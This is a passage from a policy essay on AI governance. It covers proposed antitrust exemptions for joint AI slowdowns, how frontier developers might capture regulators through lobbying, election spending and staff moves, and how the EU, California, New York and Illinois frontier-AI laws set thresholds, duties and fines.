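Schiff's summary says that price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation and boycotts would stay illegal. In the bill itself, that list limits only the provision on sharing information and assistance, not the one on joint delays. A delay meant to raise prices would fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but the missing limit might matter for a boycott with a sincere safety motive. The provision on delays covers agreements to limit the "training" of AI without specifying whose. Cloud companies could argue that it lets them jointly refuse computing time to a reckless developer, which a single supplier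 has little reason to do alone.

Senators Banks and Schiff, who sponsored the bill, have said much more about China than about slowing AI development. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. Google is one of the bill's supporters.

The bill had not become law by mid-November. The Senate sent its version to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). The defence bill offered a faster route, but reports from September leave it unclear whether the exemption was still in it. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cited a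 Bloomberg source who said the legislation was part of the defence bill. In November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass that bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, convenes on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

### Objections from officials and competitors

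The argument became much more public after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described AI companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators that would let them slow development together.

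The day after Amodei's call, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with these companies, so it has commercial reasons to object, but the steel makers in *Allied Tube* show that the worry is reasonable. Rules can also protect large firms by raising smaller rivals' costs.

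Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had a similar suspicion. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the companies would be building a barrier against competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, responded to the calls for special treatment by saying that existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also thought existing law was sufficient, and invited any lab with a concern to come and discuss it.

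These officials have good grounds for their assurances about sharing information on flaws and running tests properly, but those assurances do not settle whether a joint delay would be legal. Kanter's own distinction between sharing information about threats and behaving like a cartel suggests that a slowdown could count as cartel behavior. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

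The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* on 17 November 2026. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to it also opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred public regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent harm themselves. A third thought that the *Engineers* decision arguably stops agencies and courts from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. If so, guidance could clarify the first three kinds of agreement, but only Congress could safely authorise the fourth.

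Woodward said in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. The contributors to the Chamber's debate were still asking for it two months later, which suggests that the department had not issued any. Companies would learn from such guidance when the federal agencies were likely to sue, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Judges might still find it persuasive.

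### How much the law blocks and how much doubt deters

There is some evidence that legal doubt discourages even the safest kind of cooperation. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that in-house lawyers cannot easily let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow when someone may already be exploiting a security flaw.

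This evidence comes mainly from people who want the law changed. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep information from their rivals, and they can use antitrust law as a respectable excuse. Just Security itself acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. The case for an exemption would be stronger if a developer could name a useful, specific plan that the agencies had refused to clear.

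OpenAI's experience suggests that antitrust law is not much of a barrier to ordinary safety work. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver. According to Asianet Newsable, the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow development. The three companies also went ahead with plans for their Standards Authority without waiting for Congress.

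Antitrust law itself is a serious obstacle mainly to agreements between firms to delay. This matters because the free-rider problem is worst for delay, and having only a few firms might help most there. Companies can still slow down separately and respond to what their rivals do, but they cannot safely promise one another to wait. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that antitrust law forbids, so a developer that kept an unlawful pact could not sue one that broke it.

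An exemption might change that. If developers could legally agree on a delay, they could write financial penalties into the contract and ask a court to enforce them. This would provide the outside sanction that premise 2 requires, without a new regulator. But the Banks–Schiff bill would not oblige anyone to sign such a contract, and a company whose leaders see no need to slow down would have little reason to sign.

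## How large firms influence the rules that would bind them

A law could bind a developer that would never sign a contract to slow down. But the companies would also try to shape the law, and the regulator might end up serving them instead of the public. This risk, called regulatory capture, is the most serious objection to premise 5, that public regulation can provide the sanctions that voluntary rules lack.

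### Stigler's theory and later definitions

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and get rules that mainly benefit them, because the state can do things for companies that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had by then not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

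His explanation resembles Olson's theory of small groups. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to five firms and costs 100 million households $10 each. Each firm gains $200 million, enough to justify a large lobbying budget, but an afternoon spent studying the proposal would be worth more to a household than the $10 it could save. If a few firms can cooperate on safety more easily than many, they can also lobby together more easily, as long as they want the same thing.

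Stigler had in mind strict rules that protect established firms. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as industry influence that results in policy that harms the public interest. Weak rules, unenforced rules and missing rules can all qualify. Influence that leads to good policy does not, and Wei and colleagues think some industry involvement is necessary because companies know the technology. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest requires, and because a government may choose weak rules for its own reasons, such as fear of falling behind China.

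Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about American AI policy. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation. They most often named these channels of influence:

- setting the agenda, for example by steering debate towards some problems and away from others (15 of 17 interviews);
- direct advocacy to policymakers (13);
- influence over academic research (10);
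- control of information (9);
- officials' deference to people of high status (7);
- influence over the media (7).

These counts record what informed outsiders noticed and do not measure how much any channel changed policy. The companies themselves were not interviewed.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture and report 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were framing public debate and evading existing laws. Birhane and her colleagues call capture an emergency but say their study does not measure its extent. To measure it, a researcher would need to know what the rules would have been without the companies' influence.

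### Lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending each quarter. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) gives a baseline from the third quarter of 2023, when Anthropic had only just registered to lobby. For the first half of 2026, the figures below for Anthropic and OpenAI come from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and those for Google and Microsoft from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Apple's from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), and the rest from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A dash means these reports give no figure.

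| Company | July–September 2023 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.1 million | – | $5.9 million |
| Apple | $1.8 million | – | $3.1 million |
| Google | $3.0 million | about $6.5 million | – |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | about $5 million | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | at least $50,000 | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | – | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

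The big technology firms were already spending millions on lobbying, and Google and Microsoft have barely changed their quarterly spending since 2023. Most of the growth comes from companies newer to lobbying in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*) and 15% more in the third. Still, Meta alone spent slightly more in the third quarter than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined.

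The three companies' lobbying figures add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts their spending at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute.

These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by the spring, so its third-quarter lobbying cost about 0.03% of three months' revenue at that rate. Low spending is therefore poor evidence of low influence, and any of these firms could spend ten times as much if it saw a reason to.

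Lobbying filings list topics but not the positions companies took. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, tests of frontier models and antitrust protection for sharing information. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, but Anthropic has publicly supported tight limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia has opposed them, so they spent some of their lobbying money on opposing sides.

### Election spending

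The same division appeared in the congressional elections of November 2026, when two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

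| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Well-known backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

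The victory caused problems for the winners. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Both networks largely avoided the close races that followed. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used election filings to show that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

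Political spending did not buy the industry reliable allies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere after campaigning against the industry or its data centres.

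The super PAC figures are inconsistent with an AI safety advocate's claim, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but they leave out personal fortunes. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave a total of $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Those donors had many aims besides AI policy.

Opponents of regulation also have a procedural advantage that these totals do not measure. A federal law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible veto, so a company that opposes a new rule needs to block it at only one of those stages. The same obstacles stop the industry when it wants a law passed. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) notes that AI companies had tried and failed to get Congress to bar the states from regulating AI. The process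 makes it hard to change the existing rules, which in 2026 were voluntary at the federal level and binding in a few states.

### Expertise and staff

Regulators depend on companies for knowledge. An agency that wants to limit dangerous models has to know what they can do, and the developer usually finds out first. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who recognise their own ignorance ask the dominant firms for help, although those firms have an interest in the answer. Von Knebel points out in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that agencies also have small budgets, struggle to hire technical staff and cannot easily see trade secrets.

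Some of the ways firms try to influence rules are open to public inspection. Before making a rule, an American agency normally invites written comments and has to consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments contained less technical evidence than other comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming agencies with it. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

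Tran and colleagues say the finding counts against one form of capture, but it covers only comments, not private meetings. They also measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not its effect on final rules. Earlier research on that effect is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others showing that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence, and Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

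People also move between companies and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic, and Michael Kratsios came to the White House science office from Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. Birhane and colleagues mention Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral. These are individual cases, and there is no firm count of such moves to compare with the lobbying figures.

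An official who hopes for a job in the industry may regulate it less strictly. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But an agency that refused to hire anyone from industry would have few people who understood how developers train and test frontier models.

### The state as customer and shareholder

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such a contract is small for a company with billions in revenue, but an agency that has built its work around a model may not want a regulator to withdraw that model.

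The government may also become a part-owner of AI companies. Kommersant's *FT* (2026) mentions reports that the administration was discussing stakes in the leading ones, and VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman floated giving the government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking, that stake would be worth $70 billion. A rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund $7 billion. That is about a thousandth of annual federal spending, so the effect on the budget would be small. The political effect could be larger if the fund paid dividends directly to citizens, as Altman envisages.

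Other plans would make voters shareholders without involving the state. Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, at a cost of about $10.5 billion, and Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Whatever the donors' motives, these gifts would give more people a reason to want the companies' share prices to rise.

### Retirement savings as a political constraint

Millions of Americans have a financial reason to oppose strict rules on big technology firms, because six of these firms make up about 31% of the index that many retirement funds follow. If a strict rule cut the value of all six by 10%, the index would fall by about 3.1%, and someone with $100,000 in it would lose roughly $3,100. Savers would see the loss at once, but nobody could point to an accident that the rule had prevented. A politician who expected voters to object might avoid the rule even if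 no company had lobbied against it. The companies' investment in data centres also supports economic growth, which gives politicians another reason to be cautious.

Officials do respond to markets. In April 2025 President Trump suspended most of his new tariffs for 90 days, a week after announcing them. American shares had fallen by about 12% in four days, and the government bond market was under strain. That fall was nearly four times as large as the one in the example, and the policy behind it affected almost every company.

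There is little direct evidence that officials have spared AI firms to protect savers. The closest case is a resolution that progressive members of the House introduced on 29 October 2026 to oppose bailing out AI companies if the boom collapsed. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) notes that nobody had proposed such a bailout. Trump's stated reasons for rejecting strict rules have concerned competition and growth more than pensions.

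There is considerable evidence that government acts against AI firms despite their influence. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to demand that Anthropic restrict access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it later lifted the restrictions. It also reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The FTC confirmed its investigation of the leading developers the day after the White House Accord, and has since sent legal demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

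OpenAI and Anthropic were unlisted when these actions began, so Nvidia and Meta are better tests of whether stock market weight protects a company. In April 2025 the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion. A few months later, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration allowed the sales again and arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Officials defended the reversal as a way to keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology.

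The FTC spent five years trying to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the agency lost in November 2025 because a judge found that competition from TikTok and YouTube meant Meta was not a monopolist. A heavy weight in the index did not stop either action from starting.

Savers could also lose from too little regulation. Suppose a rule would lower the six firms' value by 2%, but an AI disaster would halve it. The rule would raise the firms' expected value if it cut the chance of the disaster by more than four percentage points. If it cut the chance by less, a politician would need reasons other than share prices to support it, such as the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

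### How regulation can raise rivals' costs

Large firms sometimes gain from strict rules, as Stigler's airlines did. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs more. For instance, a company with highly automated factories might welcome an industry-wide wage rise because rivals with more workers would pay more. Unlike a price war, this does not require the dominant firm to lose money first or drive anyone out of business.

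A fixed cost of complying with a safety rule can work the same way. Suppose every developer has to spend $50 million a year on audits and reports, and each sells subscriptions at $200 a year.

| Subscriptions | Annual revenue | Compliance cost per subscription | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $20 billion | $0.50 | 0.25% |
| 5 million | $1 billion | $10 | 5% |
| 1 million | $200 million | $50 | 25% |

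If smaller firms leave the market or raise their prices, the largest may be able to charge more. With q subscriptions, a price rise of Δp and a compliance cost of F, its gain is

q × Δp − F

The largest firm breaks even if it can add 50 cents to its price without losing customers. If it can add a dollar, it collects $100 million more, pays $50 million for compliance and is $50 million better off.

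A rule that drives out small rivals lets large firms charge more only if those rivals were keeping prices down. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mainly compete with one another, losing a small developer may not let any of them raise prices. Open-weight models put more pressure on prices because they trail the best closed models by only a few months and many companies can run them. A rule that open-weight developers could not afford to follow would therefore help the leading firms more than one that affected only small sellers of closed models.

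### The charge against frontier developers and their reply

Critics apply this theory to the companies that asked for binding rules in September 2026. The newsletter AI Central calls their safety campaign regulatory capture. It argues that the White House Accord describes controls the signatories already have, and that its line about turning them into law would let those companies write rules that impose costs only on newcomers. In the formula, F would then be zero for the largest firm, so any price rise would be pure gain.

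That claim goes too far, because the timetable CNA reported in December implies that some of the controls were not yet in place. AI Central also notes that the Accord is less strict than the rules the companies had publicly demanded, which is odd if they wanted strict rules to exclude rivals.

The developers reply that they want rules for themselves and exemptions for small firms. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that regulation should not slow down smaller companies and open-source developers. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules with an annual revenue threshold of around $100 million. California's frontier law also uses a revenue threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

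Exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue would free the smallest firm in the table from the whole burden and give it an advantage over the others, but it would not help the firm with $1 billion. A developer with $490 million in revenue would pay nothing, while one with $510 million would pay almost 10% of its revenue, so a company near the threshold might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger rival. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing the duties in. They could also tie the duties to a model's capabilities, but then a small firm with a dangerous model would have to pay.

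A developer that has already paused its training, as OpenAI did, also gains if a rule makes its rivals pause. Salop and Scheffman's theory explains why the developer would ask for such a rule, but doesn't show whether the rule is worth having. For example, DuPont was the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It supported international limits on them from 1986, when it was well placed to sell substitutes, and the limits still protected the ozone layer.

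Companies also accuse one another of seeking regulatory capture when the accuser just wants to avoid a rule. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations. An exemption that keeps small competitors in the market is better evidence about capture than what either side says about its motives.

### Rival lobbies and the choice of regulator

Some of the opposition to AI developers comes from other large companies. On 19 November 2026 FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, reports their complaint that Washington has listened mainly to the companies that build AI and left out those that use it. For example, developers must report incidents to the government but not to the businesses that rely on their models.

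These companies want to know more about failures but do not always want tougher enforcement. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, warned that abruptly shutting down a model for safety reasons could endanger businesses that had built it into critical systems. The council may therefore support disclosure rules but oppose letting a regulator shut down a model. It also represents seven very large customers, whose interests may differ from those of small businesses or people harmed by AI systems.

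Still, such groups matter because Stigler's logic is weaker when organised interests oppose each other. Disagreements among the developers have a similar effect. Anthropic spends money to support rules that Brockman's money helps to defeat, so concentration has not made the industry united politically. The public loses the protection of this disagreement on issues where the leading firms agree.

The risk of capture is an objection to private regulators as well as public ones. Wei and colleagues include influence over auditors and standards organisations among the mechanisms of capture, and firms hardly need to capture a body they control from the start. An industry that appoints and pays its own inspectors already has much of what Stigler expected firms to seek from the state.

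A captured public regulator can be worse than self-regulation because it can use the law to bar newcomers from operating, which the planned Standards Authority could not do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other groups could also capture a central AI regulator, including lawyers, doctors and teachers whose livelihoods AI threatens. They might use it to block useful products that pose no special danger.

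Premise 5 therefore needs more support than the danger of self-regulation provides. It holds only if a public agency is harder for the firms to control than a body of their own, by enough to outweigh the extra damage a captured agency could do. The best reason to expect this is that outsiders can take part in an agency's work. Civil society groups and universities can submit evidence, rival companies can lobby, and voters can punish the politicians who oversee the agency, as they tried to do in November. None of these groups has a right to be heard by a body that three developers set up for themselves.

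## What public regulation could add, and where it could fail

A public agency is worth the risk of capture only if it can do things that an industry body cannot. A voluntary scheme by itself cannot compel firms to disclose information, fine a firm that resigns, cover firms that refuse to join, or impose an auditor that a firm cannot dismiss. The laws in force in December 2026 compel some disclosure and apply to every large developer, but American fines are tiny for companies of this size, and no American law takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

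### Powers that a voluntary scheme lacks

An agency with the power to demand companies' records could settle questions that Wang and colleagues had to leave open, such as whether the firms that scored zero for protecting their model weights had poor security or had kept their security measures secret.

A law also binds firms that would rather stay out. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but it still has to obey the Act. Neither Meta nor Google had signed the Paris call, so nobody can hold them to it. Its signatories promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit.

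The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from India, where the state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors. The plants chose and paid these auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the choice of auditor mattered by itself. But both groups of plants had to be audited, so requiring audits was not enough to make auditors report honestly.

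### Why a few firms are easier to inspect

Concentration is part of the case for regulating AI, and it also makes regulation easier. An agency with 100 inspectors could assign 20 to each of the five largest American developers. If the agency had to oversee more than 3,000 firms, as FINRA does, each inspector would be responsible for about 30 firms.

Regulators also have few models to check. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful exceed 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in several American laws. Analysts expect about 30 models to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so regulators will have many more to check unless lawmakers raise the threshold.

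Training runs of that size are hard to hide. For 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the time needed is

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 million seconds

or about 15 days. With 1,000 chips it would take four years. Many runs use slower, more precise arithmetic and would take longer still. Anyone who wants to cross the threshold within a few months therefore needs a large data centre, with a power supply and usually building permits that officials can trace.

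Cloud companies could do some of the checking. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make them verify their customers' identities, as banks must, and keep records and enforce rules for the government. If the law required every cloud company to stop serving a developer, none would lose business to the others by obeying. But this would do little about Google, Meta and SpaceX, which would be reporting on themselves, so an agency would need its own inspectors at those companies.

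Having few firms also makes the most severe penalty, a shutdown, harder to use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Peach Bottom because other power stations could replace its output. Shutting down one of five leading AI developers would disrupt a much larger share of the industry's customers, and the developer would know that officials were reluctant to do it.

### The laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois

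Only the European and Californian laws in the table were in force in December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million for the heaviest duties |
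| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Civil fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
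| Status in December 2026 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model above the threshold has it. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Of the four laws, the Act comes closest to providing an auditor that the developer cannot dismiss. By December the Commission had held the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

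California's approach requires less expertise from the state. A large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following the framework, failing to publish required documents or making false statements, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This makes breaking some voluntary commitments a legal offence, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

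According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's reports are public, whereas the EU requires developers to disclose similar information directly to regulators. Public reports let customers and researchers check a company's claims, but companies can tell regulators about weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish. For models that developers use only internally, California settled on confidential summaries of their assessments, which late amendments removed from public view, an analysis for the California Assembly shows. Other amendments limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so the state may never hear about some near misses.

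Of the three states, only Illinois will require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. That is more than the White House Accord requires. But developers still hire the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks that developers write.

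### Attempts to replace the state laws

The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws. In December 2025, an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law.

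Congress does have that power. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits from developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of the three state laws allows such an emergency order.

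The original bill would have barred new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, is now rewriting it so that stronger state laws survive. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

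Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate from January. They would normally need four Republican senators to bring a bill to a final vote. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

### Thresholds set by compute and revenue

A regulator can estimate a model's training compute before it is trained, from the number of chips and how long they will run, but cannot measure in advance what the model will be able to do. Compute is therefore convenient for deciding which models need a closer look, but imperfect as a measure of danger. Ansari cites four ways to build a very capable model below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model, or use more compute when the model answers questions. In Ansari's illustration, a system that would need 10²⁶ training operations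 if it answered in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if it tried each problem many times and chose the best answer. The lower figure is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

The thresholds can also cover too many models as chips become cheaper. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in a day and a half. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

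A revenue threshold spares firms that cannot afford the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a firm's models are. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $2 billion in 2025 with no product on sale. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California would require a transparency report and incident reports but not a safety framework. A company with $400 billion in revenue would have none of these duties for a model just below the compute threshold. The EU sets no revenue threshold, which avoids the gap for start-ups but puts its strictest duties on small firms too.

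### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if its gain exceeds the fine it expects to pay. A fine therefore deters if

p × F > g

where p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the breach, F is the fine and g is the company's gain. Suppose a developer could make an extra $200 million by skipping a month of tests, and has a 10% chance of being caught and fined. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion.

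Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $12.1 billion, or 11 days of revenue. Alphabet takes in $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, every 78 seconds. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be for each fine to deter Alphabet.

| Gain from the breach | With a $1 million fine | With a $12.1 billion fine |
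|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.004% |
| $10 million | Cannot deter | 0.08% |
| $200 million | Cannot deter | 1.7% |
| $2 billion | Cannot deter | 17% |
| $15 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Even if every violation were punished, it would take more than 200 to outweigh a gain of $200 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum fine at $10 million, which Alphabet would earn in 13 minutes. If SB 53 influences large developers, it will probably be because they want to avoid bad publicity, lawsuits and disputes with officials.

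The comparison is too favourable to the EU in some ways. The Commission may impose much less than the 3% maximum, and it may take years to do so. It opened an investigation in 2010 into how Google treated rival shopping services and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017. Google's last appeal failed in 2024. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine paid after seven years costs a company about half as much in today's money as one paid immediately. But using the power to withdraw a model can hurt a company sooner, because it stops sales immediately.

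Raising the chance of detection has the same effect in the formula as raising the fine. Detection is easier when there are few firms, because inspectors can visit all of them. Employees can also help, and Illinois requires large developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. State officials still decide whether to punish. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws, and California lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties.

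The condition also holds only if the company survives to pay, which it may not after a catastrophe. For such risks, an agency needs the power to block a release.

### Public promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States can already punish some broken promises. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which Cato relies on in its defence of voluntary rules, bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

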